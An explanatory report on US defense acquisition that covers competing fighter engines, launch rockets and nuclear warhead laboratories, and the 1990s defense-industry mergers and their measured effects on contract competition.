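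The evidence that reliability improved is much thinner than the evidence on price. Gansler and colleagues do not say how or when reliability was measured, and the RAND study they cite at the end of the passage contains no reliability figures. New missiles also tend to become more reliable as engineers find and correct faults. Separating this from the effect of competition would require a comparison with a similar missile that had only one producer, and Gansler and colleagues do not give one.

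Lyon found that quality problems often precede the addition of a second source, which is another reason for caution. A service that adds a producer after an unusually bad year will probably see better results the next year even if the new producer contributes nothing, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate the benefit of competition. The only direct test of quality in Washington's review found no significant difference when the Pentagon moved from sole-source to competitive purchasing, but it covered spare parts, which are easier to make than guidance systems.

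Researchers have studied delivery even less. A 1993 study of Air Force contracts found less schedule growth under competitive contracts than under sole-source ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Competitive contracts also don't always involve two producers. Two suppliers may still deliver late if doing so doesn't lose them orders. During the Iraq war, the Pentagon bought mine-resistant vehicles from two companies without making them compete. Gansler and colleagues report that 120 of 122 vehicles of one type arrived late, and that the Pentagon kept awarding the companies new contracts during this time.

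## Buying two designs: fighter engines, launch rockets and nuclear warheads

Both Tomahawk producers built the same missile, so buying from both gave the Navy no protection against a design fault. The United States has paid for two independent designs for its fighter engines, launch rockets and nuclear warheads. But in each field the two designs shared something, such as a part or an owner, that limited the protection.

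### What was wrong with the F100

Pratt & Whitney's F100 engine entered service in 1974 in the twin-engine F-15 fighter. The engine produced thrust of eight times its weight, as the Air Force had asked, but it wore out quickly and sometimes stopped working in flight.

The wear came from how pilots used the engine. Its power let them maneuver in new ways, and they moved the throttle far more often than the designers had expected. Each movement heats or cools the engine, and the repeated expansion and contraction cracks its parts. The Air Force had specified 1,765 full-throttle changes over the engine's life, but by November 1979 it projected 10,360. Technicians inspected the inside of 557 engines with a new fiber-optic instrument and rejected 23 percent.

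The stoppages were called stall-stagnations. A disturbance in the airflow stalled the compressor blades, and if the engine did not recover on its own, the pilot had to shut it down and restart it. An F-15 pilot could keep flying on the other engine, and by early 1979 F-15s had made 50 single-engine landings for this reason. The Air Force had also chosen the F100 for the F-16, which has only one engine.

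The Air Force and Pratt could not agree on who should pay for repairs. Pratt had met the specification. *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines* (1993), a RAND study by Camm, reports that Pratt had also warned during development that the engine would be expensive to maintain, and that officials had told it to worry about that later. In November 1977 the general in charge of the Air Force's fighters complained that all his tactical capability depended on one engine. Two years later, strikes at several of Pratt's subcontractors threatened to leave new fighters without engines.

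General Electric's alternative avoided the wear problem partly because it began with a different requirement. The F100 contract, which Pratt won in February 1970, set no durability standard for throttle changes. Four months later the same Air Force division hired General Electric to develop the F101 engine for the B-1 bomber under a contract that included such a standard. If the division had given General Electric the fighter specification instead, a second team of engineers might well have produced an engine with the same weakness.

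### A second engine from a bomber program

General Electric had lost the engine contests for the F-14, F-15 and F-16. In 1975 it used its own money to build a demonstration engine, the F101X, from components based on the bomber engine and on its smaller F404. General Electric hoped to sell it to the Navy for the F-14, but the Navy did not want to pay the likely cost of about $1 billion. The Air Force was more interested, because the engine appeared to solve both of the F100's main problems and gave the service something to threaten Pratt with.

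In February 1979 the Air Force signed a $79.7 million contract for a limited development program that would produce engines for test flights but not one ready for production. GAO's *Is The Joint Air Force/Navy Alternate Engine Program Workable?* (1980) concluded that the program was not workable as it then stood, and GAO doubted that a usable engine would be available when the services needed it. The Pentagon replied that it fully expected to fix the existing engines anyway. GAO's objection was reasonable, since the Air Force had to add a full-scale development contract in November 1982 and operational units received the first engines only in 1986, seven years after the original contract.

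The main contracts for the new engine, now called the F110, came to about $242 million before later additions. That was cheap for a second fighter engine because the bomber program had already paid about $700 million to develop the F101. The F110 also shared parts and tooling with other engines. President Reagan revived the B-1 bomber in 1981, and the Air Force chose a related General Electric engine for its tankers at about the same time. Camm reports that the longer production runs and common tooling reduced the F110's production cost by 25 percent.

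Pratt lobbied Congress to stop the program, but this strengthened the Air Force's support for it. The Air Force was also paying Pratt to improve the F100, though it initially gave General Electric much more money. The improved version, the F100-PW-220, had a digital control system and longer-lasting parts.

### The award of 1984 and the years after it

In 1983 the Air Force asked both companies to bid on about 2,000 engines for fiscal years 1985 to 1990, with prices for several possible shares of the order. Pratt made an attractive offer for the whole order but raised its price steeply for anything less. *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was* (2025) notes that Pratt nearly lost all of the first year's engines as a result.

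The Air Force announced its decision on February 3, 1984. It ordered engines for only one year: 120 from General Electric for F-16s and 40 from Pratt for F-15s. Pratt still sold more engines than General Electric for that year, because the Air Force had already ordered another 120 from Pratt without competition.

GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984) found that splitting the order between two companies cost more than giving it all to either one. In return, the Air Force expected savings in later competitions, more responsive contractors, a larger production base for mobilization, and protection against disruption. GAO judged the decision reasonable. The companies' offers for the whole order were comparable, but General Electric made the better offer for a split order, mainly because of its warranty.

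Pratt had been the only supplier, so any split was a loss and it had good reason to fight for all the business. After the first award, however, it had to bid seriously for a share. It cut its warranty prices and made a better offer for the next year.

| Fiscal year | General Electric | Pratt & Whitney | General Electric's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| 1986 | 184 | 159 | 54% |
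| 1987 | 205 | 160 | 56% |
| 1988 | 147 | 181 | 45% |
| 1989 | 100 | 159 | 39% |
| 1990 | 39 | 70 | 36% |

Over these six years the companies sold 1,564 engines under the competition, split almost evenly. Their shares varied enough to suggest that neither company could count on a comfortable minimum, unlike the "happy losers" of some missile programs. The yearly competition continued until 1994.

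### Better engines, uncertain savings

Both engines were much better than the original F100. The following figures are from Camm, as cited in *Impact of Continuous Competition on Operations and Support Costs* (Gansler, Lucyshyn and Vorhis, 2011).

| Measure | Original F100 | F110 | Improved F100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall-stagnations per 1,000 flight hours | 0.2–1 | 0 | 0–0.05 |
| Cost per flight hour | $585 | $215–315 | $285–345 |
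| Maintenance hours per flight hour | 8.5 | 3.3–4.3 | 4.0–4.6 |
| Engine removals per 1,000 flight hours | 7.3 | 3.0–4.0 | 3.6–4.4 |
| Life of the hottest parts, in throttle cycles | 1,800 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

The improved F100 came close to the F110 on every measure, so the Air Force got most of the benefit from its old supplier as well. This suggests that the threat of losing sales mattered at least as much as General Electric's different design.

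Competition explains only part of the improvement. Stalls had already fallen from 9 per 1,000 engine hours in early 1976 to 4.1 by the end of 1977, before General Electric had a contract. Engineers also understood throttle wear much better by the 1980s. Camm also attributes the program's success to the low technical risk of modifying existing engines, an experienced Air Force engine office, and the nature of the contracts. The people he interviewed thought the companies would have designed the same engines even without the demanding warranties.

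The savings are harder to establish. Letts and McGinn say in *To help supply chain challenge, DoD should revive Second Sourcing* that the second engine saved $2 billion to $3 billion over 20 years. Gansler and colleagues gave the same range in 2009, citing a 1985 study by Kennedy. No operational unit had received either new engine by 1985, so the figure was a forecast. The Air Force based its own forecast of $3 billion on buying 250 fighters a year, although its budget already provided for fewer than 160.

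The 2011 report by Gansler and colleagues contains a much larger estimate. It reproduces yearly savings from a 1988 study by Mayes that add up to $9.55 billion on buying engines and $7.96 billion on operating them, in 1983 dollars. These sums can't be right as totals for the five years they cover. The Air Force ordered 1,455 engines under the competition in those years, so the saving on purchases alone would be about $6.6 million an engine, but the roughly 3,000 engines Pratt had delivered by 1984 had cost only a little over $3 million each. The yearly figures may be successive estimates of the same long-term saving, in which case adding them counts it several times. The final year's two figures add up to $3.9 billion, which is much closer to the other forecasts.

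GAO later cited a saving of about 21 percent of life-cycle cost, based on Air Force data from the first four years. That figure was also partly a projection, since the engines would fly for decades. Competition probably saved money, particularly on maintenance, but nobody has shown how much.

The second engine protected the F-16 fleet, because a fault in one design would ground only part of it. The F-15s got much less protection, because the Air Force kept buying Pratt's F100 for them. A serious fault in that engine could still have grounded nearly all of its F-15s at once.

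### One engine for the F-35

Congress wanted to repeat this arrangement for the F-35. In the mid-1990s all three companies competing to design the aircraft planned to use a version of Pratt's F119, the engine of the F-22, so Pratt was likely to become the only supplier of engines for new American fighters. In 1996 Congress told the Pentagon to provide for "adequate engine competition" (Gertler 2011, *F-35 Alternate Engine Program*). Pratt developed the F135 from the F119. General Electric worked with the British company Rolls-Royce to develop the F136 from the engine it had unsuccessfully offered for the F-22. The F135 was to enter production first, and the F136 was to compete with it a few years later.

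The two engines had different cores, but both had to fit the same aircraft. On the F-35B, which can land vertically, both also depended on a lift system made by Rolls-Royce, so a fault in that system would have affected every F-35B, whichever engine it had.

The Pentagon supported the second engine for a decade, then tried to cancel it in its fiscal year 2007 budget. GAO's *Tactical Aircraft* (2006) criticized the decision for lacking a comprehensive analysis. Congress continued to fund the engine, and on three occasions GAO calculated how much competition would have to save to recoup the remaining investment.

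| Date of estimate | Further investment needed | Saving needed to recover it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2007 | $3.6–4.5 billion | 10.3–12.3% |
| March 2008 | $3.5–4.5 billion | 9–11% |
| March 2010 | $4.5–5.7 billion | 10.1–12.6% |

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) put the life-cycle cost of a single engine design at $53.4 billion. The extra investment in a second was 7 to 8 percent of that. The percentage saving needed to recover this investment was higher, presumably because the government would pay for the second engine years before seeing the savings, and because competition would not cover every engine. GAO thought savings of this size plausible, since the data on F-16 engines showed at least as much. But those data were uncertain, and the F-16 competition had begun with a troubled engine and a dissatisfied customer, which was not true of the F135.

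The Pentagon did not accept the comparison. Ashton Carter, its head of acquisition, said it had been unable to substantiate the "hypothesized savings," Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. In February 2010 the Pentagon estimated the second engine would need another $2.9 billion through 2016 and judged the long-term savings too doubtful to justify that. Congress had by then provided about $2.5 billion. That money could not be recovered, so it was not a good reason to continue, but it had already paid for much of the development.

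The House voted on February 16, 2011, to remove the funding, and the Pentagon terminated the program in April. General Electric and Rolls-Royce considered continuing with their own money, and the House passed language requiring the Pentagon to preserve the existing engines and tooling so that they could. The companies gave up on December 2, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program* (2012).

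Faults in the F135 later affected the entire fleet. In June 2014 an engine broke apart and caught fire as an F-35A took off in Florida, and the military grounded every F-35 for about two weeks. In December 2022 an F-35B crashed in Texas because of an engine vibration problem. Pratt stopped delivering engines for about two months, and operators then had to modify the whole fleet. An F136 would probably have made little difference in 2014, because few would have been in service. By 2022 it might have kept many aircraft flying and new ones arriving. Neither interruption lasted long enough to prove that the second engine would have been worth several billion dollars, but a fault like the one in 2014 would ground far more aircraft in the 2030s, when the fleet will be much larger.

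The question of a second engine returned in 2023, because newer electronics needed more cooling than the F135 was designed to provide. General Electric offered the XA100, an independent design that can change its airflow in flight to save fuel or increase thrust. The Air Force chose to upgrade the F135 instead. Letts and McGinn report that Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall gave cost as the main reason. The XA100 also did not readily fit the F-35B. The lobbying group Citizens Against Government Waste (CAGW, 2023) praised the decision and accused the second engine's supporters in Congress of acting for local interests. Pratt is still developing the upgrade, and the F135 remains the only engine for the F-35.

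A second engine was affordable for the F-16 because General Electric had already developed most of one. The F136 cost roughly ten times as much in government contracts before it was finished, or about four to five times as much after adjusting for inflation. An independent design is cheapest to obtain when another program has already paid for its most expensive part, which a government cannot always arrange.

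### Two rockets, one owner

In the early 1980s the government intended to launch nearly all its satellites on the space shuttle. Air Force officials objected to depending on one vehicle, and in 1985 they ordered ten large Titan rockets to supplement it. The shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, before any of the new Titans were ready. In April an older Titan exploded seconds after liftoff. Solid-fuel boosters caused both accidents, but the boosters and their faults were different. For more than a year the military had no way to launch its heaviest satellites.

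In the 1990s the Air Force planned to choose one new family of rockets. It decided to support two when forecasts showed enough commercial satellite launches to sustain both, and in 1998 it gave Boeing and Lockheed Martin $500 million each toward developing the Delta IV and the Atlas V. Both rockets first flew in 2002. Most of the expected commercial customers never came, so the government had to pay for two underused production lines.

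A 2003 law directs the president to ensure, as far as practicable, that the United States has at least two launch vehicles, or families of them, able to carry any national security payload. It does not require them to have different owners. In December 2006 Boeing and Lockheed combined their rocket businesses into a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA). The Pentagon accepted the loss of competition because ULA would keep both rockets in production. This kept the protection against a design fault in either rocket but gave up the pressure on price that had been the main purpose of most missile second sources.

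The two rockets also depended on the same upper-stage engine. Both the Atlas V and the Delta IV used versions of the RL10, which dates from around 1960. Their first stages had little in common, since the Atlas V used a Russian engine that burned kerosene and the Delta IV an American one that burned hydrogen. In October 2012 a fuel leak caused the RL10 on a Delta IV to lose thrust. The rocket still delivered its GPS satellite, but the investigation held up both rocket families. The next Atlas V, which was due to launch a military spaceplane that month, did not fly until December.

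The Russian engine became a different kind of problem in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea and Congress restricted the engine's use for military launches. The Delta IV could have replaced the Atlas V, but only at a much higher price. Here the second design was useful mainly as a fallback while ULA developed a new rocket, the Vulcan.

### SpaceX and the shares of 2020 and 2025

SpaceX developed its Falcon 9 largely for NASA and commercial customers. In 2014 it sued the Air Force for giving ULA a large order without competition, and in May 2015 the Air Force certified the Falcon 9 for military satellites. A month later a Falcon 9 broke apart on the way to the International Space Station, and in September 2016 another exploded on the launch pad. SpaceX stopped flying for several months each time. The military could keep using ULA's rockets, which had different engines, factories and owners.

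In August 2020 the military awarded ULA about 60 percent of the launches it would order over the next five years and SpaceX about 40 percent. It based ULA's share on the Vulcan, a rocket that did not fly until January 2024. It eventually assigned 26 missions to ULA and 22 to SpaceX. In April 2025 the Space Force gave SpaceX a larger share than ULA and added a third company.

| Company | Rocket | Missions awarded in 2025 | Expected value | Maker of the first-stage engine |
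|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy | 28 | $5.9 billion | SpaceX |
| ULA | Vulcan | 19 | $5.4 billion | Blue Origin |
| Blue Origin | New Glenn | 7 | $2.4 billion | Blue Origin |

The Vulcan and New Glenn rockets use the same first-stage engine, Blue Origin's BE-4. A serious fault in it could ground two of the three suppliers, which together hold 26 of the 54 missions, and leave only SpaceX flying. The third supplier adds price competition and some capacity, but the government still has only two designs to protect it against an engine fault.

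For about eight months, the delay to the Vulcan left the military with only SpaceX's rockets available for new missions of this class. ULA had sold its remaining Atlas V rockets to other customers, and the last one reserved for a national security mission flew in July 2024. The Space Force did not certify the Vulcan until March 2025, after a solid booster had lost its nozzle on the second test flight. If a long investigation had grounded the Falcon 9 during those months, the two-family policy would have been of little practical use.

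The Falcon 9 kept flying, and the Space Force moved two GPS satellites to it from the Vulcan. They launched in December 2024 and May 2025, and the Space Force gave ULA later missions in exchange. Planning such a launch normally takes about two years, but these took a few months. That speed depended on the satellites being able to fly on either rocket and on SpaceX having rockets to spare.

The Vulcan flew its first national security mission in August 2025. In February 2026 it had trouble with a solid booster again, although it delivered its payload. The Space Force paused further Vulcan launches during the investigation and moved another GPS satellite to SpaceX's Falcon 9. The government has needed its second launch design more than once. Since 2024, however, SpaceX has been the backup each time, and the military would find SpaceX much harder to replace.

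### Why there are two weapons laboratories

The Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico designed the first atomic bombs. After the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, the physicist Edward Teller argued that Los Alamos was working too slowly on the hydrogen bomb and that the country needed a second laboratory. Scientists advising the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons program, disagreed because they feared that a new laboratory would take scarce people from Los Alamos. The Air Force considered sponsoring a laboratory itself, which pressured the commission to act, and the second laboratory opened in Livermore, California, in September 1952.

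Teller's original complaint soon looked weak. Los Alamos successfully tested a hydrogen device two months later, while Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, exploded with only a small fraction of the expected force. The case for a second laboratory improved when Livermore designed a warhead small enough for the Navy's Polaris submarine missile, which entered service in 1960. The government had created Livermore for faster progress and new ideas, and its value as a backup in case of a design fault became a larger part of the argument later.

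Polaris also showed why a backup might matter. In the 1960s, inspectors found that a safety device in its W47 warhead could jam and prevent the weapon from exploding. By some accounts, the fault affected up to three-quarters of one version of the warhead. The first two models of the missile carried no other warhead, so the Navy had to rely on its newer missiles and the Air Force's weapons until the warheads were repaired.

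The United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since September 1992, so neither laboratory can test a whole warhead by detonating it. Each year the laboratories inspect sample weapons, test components and run computer simulations. Their directors then report on whether the weapons remain safe and reliable and whether any problem requires a nuclear test. Each director also appoints a "red team" of experts to challenge the laboratory's conclusions, and scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore assess each other's warheads. A reviewer from the other laboratory uses different simulation programs and has less reason to defend an old design decision.

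The reviewing laboratories are not fully independent of each other. They use much of the same data from past nuclear tests, and people move between them. The University of California managed both until 2006 and remains a partner in the organizations that run them. If an old measurement or a shared assumption about aging plutonium is wrong, both could reach the same wrong answer, and without new tests they would have fewer chances to notice the error.

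### Two warheads for each missile

The United States keeps two types of warhead for each of its long-range missile forces, so that a fault in one type does not disable the whole force.

| Missile | Warhead | Laboratory that designed the nuclear explosive |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III, based on land | W78 | Los Alamos |
| Minuteman III, based on land | W87 | Livermore |
| Trident II, on submarines | W76 | Los Alamos |
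| Trident II, on submarines | W88 | Los Alamos |

Only the land-based force has a warhead design from each laboratory. The two submarine warhead designs both come from Los Alamos, so they offer less protection against a mistake in that laboratory's methods.

The number of spare warheads matters too. The Air Force has about 400 Minuteman missiles and more than 500 W87s, so it could in principle put a W87 on every missile if the W78 failed. Outside analysts estimate that the Navy has roughly four W76s for every W88, so the W88 could replace only a fraction of the W76s. There are enough W76s to replace every W88, though the W76 is much less powerful.

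Other parts of the warheads have common suppliers. Sandia National Laboratories engineers most of the non-nuclear components, and one plant in Texas assembles all the weapons. In 2019 engineers found that a commercial capacitor, a small electronic part costing a few dollars, might not last the decades a warhead must remain in service. Programs to modernize the W88 submarine warhead and the B61 aircraft bomb had both planned to use it, and replacing it delayed each by more than a year. The fault never reached the deployed weapons, but if it had, it would have affected both types.

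The military is not publicly known to have withdrawn one of today's missile warheads because of a fault and used the other type in its place. This is weak evidence against keeping both types, since serious faults may be rare and the government would probably keep them secret. The annual reviews are useful even without such a failure, because the second laboratory can find an error in time to repair it.

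## The mergers of the 1990s and what they changed

A government can split an order between suppliers only if at least two remain. After the Cold War the American military bought far fewer weapons, and the Pentagon encouraged its suppliers to merge. Hughes Aircraft and Raytheon, for example, had been competing to build the same air-to-air missile, the AMRAAM. In 1997 Raytheon bought Hughes's defense business, which left the missile with one maker.

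### The fall in spending

The defense budget grew by 40 percent between 1980 and 1985 and then began to shrink. Mullins (2025), in *The Myths of the Last Supper*, reports that it fell 17 percent under President George H. W. Bush. The fiscal year 1994 budget, the first President Clinton requested, cut it by almost another 8 percent after inflation.

Purchases of weapons fell much further. The military has to pay its troops every year, but a service with a large stock of nearly new tanks and aircraft can put off buying more. In 1998 Eleanor Spector, the Pentagon's director of procurement, spoke of a 60 percent drop in the budget. She must have meant the money for new weapons, because the budget as a whole fell by much less. According to figures in Carril and Duggan (2020), *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, total spending on contracts, including research, maintenance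 and services, fell by only 12 percent between fiscal years 1990 and 2000, so companies that repaired aircraft had a much easier decade than those that built them.

Many weapons makers had little other business. The military bought 43 percent of the aircraft industry's output in 1977 and 66 percent in 1985, and by 1985 it also accounted for 93 percent of the work in American shipyards. Presidents and Congress also preferred to slow programs rather than cancel them, which kept production lines open but at low rates that made each weapon more expensive.

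### The Last Supper

In 1993 the secretary of defense, Les Aspin, and his deputy, William Perry, invited the heads of the largest defense companies to dinner at the Pentagon. Norman Augustine, then chief executive of Martin Marietta, later named it the Last Supper. By his account, which Mullins summarizes, 20 to 25 executives attended, and Perry showed them a graph of how many more companies there were than the shrinking budget could support. Perry expected some companies to go out of business. He encouraged the others to combine to save on overhead, and said the department would reimburse part of the cost of restructuring.

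Aspin and Perry also said that they would let the market decide which companies survived. "We will stand by and watch it happen," Perry said later of the failures he expected, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Distillation of the Defense Industry* (1998). But an internal Pentagon study in 1993 concluded that two fighter makers would be enough, where there were five, and one bomber maker, where there were three. In an interview soon after the dinner, Perry predicted that most parts of the market would shrink to a third of their mid-1980s size, according to Aviation Week's *From The Archives*.

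Executives had already heard much of this in 1992, when Donald Yockey, the Bush administration's head of acquisition, told a group of them that mergers were inevitable and that the Pentagon should not choose the winners. Yockey predicted mergers, while Perry recommended them and offered money.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Perry later told reporters he had wanted lower overhead costs and had not intended such extensive consolidation. In Federal Times' *The End of the Cold War* (2015), he said that some consolidation was probably inevitable but that it "was overdone" and had reduced competition the Pentagon needed in some programs.

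Perry's account is partly consistent with what he said in 1993. A company can cut overhead without merging, and he did talk about companies closing. But the department thought two fighter makers were enough and offered to help pay for restructuring, so it was clearly asking for consolidation. His complaint is more convincing as a judgment that the mergers went too far. Denis Bovin, an investment banker whose firm worked on many of the mergers, described a smaller role for the Pentagon. He said in 1998 that it had offered a vision and left the market to carry it out, and that Europeans were wrong to think it had engineered the mergers.

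### The case for closing factories

The argument for consolidation rested on fixed costs, which stay the same no matter how little a factory builds. In an invented example, four factories can each build 100 aircraft a year. Each factory has fixed costs of $500 million a year, and each aircraft costs another $20 million in labor and materials.

| | Four full factories | Four half-empty factories | Two full factories |
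|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft built in a year | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Fixed costs | $2 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Labor and materials | $8 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Cost of each aircraft | $25 million | $30 million | $25 million |
| Aircraft that could be added in wartime | 0 | 200 | 0 |

When orders fall by half, each aircraft costs $5 million more. Closing two factories removes that increase and saves $1 billion a year. Augustine used the same reasoning in a 1996 speech, saying that he would rather have ten strong competitors than two, but that the real choice was between ten weak ones and two strong ones.

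In the same example, the government would lose the saving if the two remaining companies raised their prices by 20 percent because they had fewer rivals. It would again pay $30 million for each aircraft. In the half-empty case, the $1 billion also keeps the capacity to build another 200 aircraft a year. Whether this spending is waste depends on how likely the government thinks a long war is.

A merger saves fixed costs only if the merged company then closes something. Closing a factory may be easier after a merger, because a company with two factories can move the work to the other one, while a company with only one would have to leave the business. Augustine, who was running Lockheed Martin at the time, claimed that the company's own merger had eliminated 14 million square feet of factory space and was saving $1.8 billion a year, most of which would reach the government through lower prices.

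### Reimbursing the cost of restructuring

Contract pricing gave companies a reason to keep half-empty factories open. As with the F-22, a company that cuts its costs keeps the benefit only until the next price negotiation. Suppose closing one of the four factories would cost $600 million for severance pay, moving equipment and cleaning up the site. Closing it would save $500 million a year, but the company would keep those savings for only one year before its prices came down. The company would lose $100 million, while the government would gain $500 million in every later year.

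The Pentagon had always paid its share of restructuring costs when a company reorganized internally, according to GAO's *Defense Industry Restructuring* (1997). In 1993 it began paying them after mergers too, which critics called "payoffs for layoffs". Congress required the Pentagon to certify that the expected savings should exceed the costs, and GAO reported that the Pentagon had done so for six business combinations by September 1998. In an account published by DVIDS, the military's news service, Paul Kaminski, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, described the payments as an incentive for the industry to become more efficient.

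| Date of GAO's report | What it covered | Costs | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1997 | Spending up to September 1996 | Companies spent $849 million, of which the Pentagon had so far reimbursed $179 million | $347 million realized by the Pentagon |
| April 1998 | Seven combinations | Companies spent $1.2 billion | Not included here |
| September 1998 | Seven combinations | Not included here | $3.3 billion expected by the Pentagon |

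Estimates by the Pentagon's auditors in GAO's *Defense Restructuring Costs* imply that the Pentagon had saved about $1.94 for each dollar it had paid. GAO's *Defense Industry Restructuring* (1998) put the number of jobs eliminated at about 18,000. Severance and other help for workers cost $115 million, less than a tenth of the $1.2 billion the companies spent, so the critics' phrase describes only a small part of that spending. GAO's *Defense Contractor Restructuring* (1998) gives the $3.3 billion forecast and confirms that restructuring had lowered the companies' operating costs by hundreds of millions of dollars.

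These savings are harder to verify than the costs. GAO said in June 1997 that most were future "cost avoidances", which do not appear in a company's accounts. Somebody has to estimate what the company would have charged if it had kept its old factories, much as studies of dual sourcing have to estimate a sole source's price. The estimates also cover only the effect of restructuring, so they would leave out any increase in prices if a merged company later bid less aggressively because it had lost a rival.

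### The main mergers, in order

Consolidation was under way before the dinner. In 1992 Hughes bought the missile business of General Dynamics, one of the two makers of the Tomahawk. That November Martin Marietta agreed to buy General Electric's aerospace division, and in December Lockheed agreed to buy General Dynamics's fighter factory in Texas. The largest mergers came later. The dates and rankings in the table come from Carril and Duggan.

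| Companies | Announced | Outcome | Rank among contractors in 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northrop and Grumman | March 1994 | Completed May 1994 | 16 and 9 |
| Lockheed and Martin Marietta | August 1994 | Completed March 1995 | 5 and 6 |
| Boeing and McDonnell Douglas | December 1996 | Completed August 1997 | 11 and 1 |
| Raytheon, Hughes Aircraft and the defense business of Texas Instruments | January 1997 | Completed December 1997 | 4, 7 and below 20 |
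| Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman | July 1997 | Abandoned July 1998 | 5, 6, 9 and 16 before the earlier mergers |

Companies also made smaller deals. In 1996 Northrop Grumman bought Westinghouse's defense electronics business, Lockheed Martin bought most of the electronics company Loral, and Boeing bought Rockwell's aerospace and defense businesses. GAO's *Defense Industry Consolidation* (1998) counted fifty recent mergers in the industry as of March 1998.

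The Justice Department and the Pentagon opposed the last merger in the table. The combined company would have received 28 percent of the Pentagon's spending on procurement and research, but the government objected more to the technologies it would control than to its size. The Pentagon listed only two companies with a proven ability to supply airborne early-warning radar, and these were evidently the two that wanted to merge. Attorney General Janet Reno argued that innovation in electronic warfare would suffer.

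The government was also worried about vertical integration, in which a company owns businesses that supply it. A company that builds both fighters and radars can choose its own radar for each new fighter, even if another company makes a better one. The other company then gets less work and may leave the business. Augustine himself warned in 1996 that some aerospace companies had begun to shut out independent suppliers.

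The government asked Lockheed Martin to sell some of its electronics businesses, and the company refused. After the Justice Department sued, the companies abandoned the merger. Jacques Gansler, who had succeeded Kaminski, denied that the policy had changed. He said the Pentagon still wanted the efficiency of fewer companies but would stop a merger that left it with only one.

### Fifty-one companies into five

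The best-known figure for this consolidation is the fall from 51 prime contractors to five. The Department of Defense's 2022 report on competition places the fall in the 1990s and credits the figure to a 2002 government commission. An earlier version of the count means something rather different.

In July 1998 Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote that five large aerospace and electronics suppliers had been 51 separate companies 14 years earlier. The count starts in 1984, so it includes deals made during the Cold War, and it covers major subcontractors as well as prime contractors. It includes only companies that became part of those five, so it leaves out other large contractors such as United Technologies, General Electric and the shipbuilder Newport News, which were all among the Pentagon's 20 largest in both 1990 and 2000.

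The two versions also differ on the fifth surviving company, which is Litton in 1998 and General Dynamics in the 2022 report. Northrop Grumman bought Litton in 2001, so all 51 predecessors should by then have belonged to four companies, and adding General Dynamics should have raised the total above 51. It seems that somebody updated the list of survivors and kept the old number, unless the commission made a new count and also got 51.

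The five largest contractors' share of Pentagon contract spending rose from 21.7 percent in 1990 to 31.3 percent in 2000. Mergers account for most of the increase. If the companies that later merged had already been combined in 1990, the top five would have had about 28.8 percent that year. The shift was large, but other companies still received more than two-thirds of the spending in 2000.

### Suppliers of each type of weapon

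Supplier counts for each type of weapon are more useful than a total, because a buyer of missiles cares how many companies make missiles. These counts come from the 2022 report.

| Type of weapon | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Expendable launch vehicles | 6 | 2 | 2 |
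| Helicopters | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Some of the numbers for 2020 are too low. Acquisition Talk's *What's missing from analysis of competition in the defense industry?* points out that counting only "expendable" launch vehicles excludes SpaceX, whose rockets are partly reusable. SpaceX was by then one of the military's two main launch companies. The list includes General Dynamics as the only maker of tracked vehicles. It omits the American arm of BAE Systems, which builds the Army's Bradley fighting vehicle, perhaps because the parent company is British. Acquisition Talk adds that companies such as General Atomics and Kratos, which make high-performance drones, could plausibly compete for some aircraft contracts.

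Other counts overstate competition. The three makers of fixed-wing aircraft in 2020 were Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, but Northrop Grumman was building bombers and surveillance aircraft, not complete fighters, so only two companies offered a current fighter. The satellite count includes Hughes, which sold its satellite factory to Boeing in 2000.

The main pattern holds despite these errors. By 1998, the number of missile makers had fallen from 13 to 3 and the number of aircraft makers from 8 to 3. Neither number has changed since.

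### What happened to contracts

Carril and Duggan made the most careful study of the mergers' effects. They sorted 4.3 million contract actions (awards and changes to existing contracts) from fiscal years 1985 to 2001 into 97 markets, such as guided missiles or engines, and measured how concentrated each market was each year.

Their measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares. It equals 1 when one company has the whole market and is close to 0 when there are many small ones. If two companies with shares s and t merge and nothing else changes, the index rises by

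(s + t)² − s² − t² = 2st.

Two companies with 10 percent each therefore raise it by 0.02.

Carril and Duggan calculated how much each merger should have increased concentration in each market, given the companies' shares in the three years before it. Comparing more and less concentrated markets directly could mislead, because a company may dominate a market by being better than its rivals. Martin Marietta had about 21 percent of the market for guns and similar weapons, where Lockheed sold almost nothing, so their merger should have had almost no effect there. In guided missiles, Lockheed had 21.6 percent and Martin Marietta 4.9 percent, so the concentration index should have risen by 0.02. In the following year, the index actually rose by 0.006 for guns and 0.04 for missiles. If contracts then changed more in markets like missiles than in markets like guns, the mergers are the likely cause.

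The table gives the estimated effect of a merger between two companies that each have 10 percent of a market.

| Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Share of spending awarded without competition or after only one bid | Up 6.8 percentage points, from an average of 42% |
| Share of spending under fixed-price contracts | Down 5.1 percentage points, from an average of 85% |
| Total spending in the market | Down about 9%, though chance could more easily explain this result |

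Most of the spending that moved out of fixed-price contracts went to cost-plus contracts, under which the government reimburses a company's costs and adds a fee. The government then bears more of the risk of cost overruns. Carril and Duggan suggest that merged companies may have had the bargaining power to demand these terms.

The blocked merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman helps test whether mergers reduced competition or companies merged in markets where they already expected less of it. If the second explanation were right, the markets where these two companies overlapped should have become less competitive even though the merger never happened, but they did not. Carril and Duggan also simulated random mergers among large contractors, and only 4 percent of these showed an effect on competition as strong as that of the real mergers.

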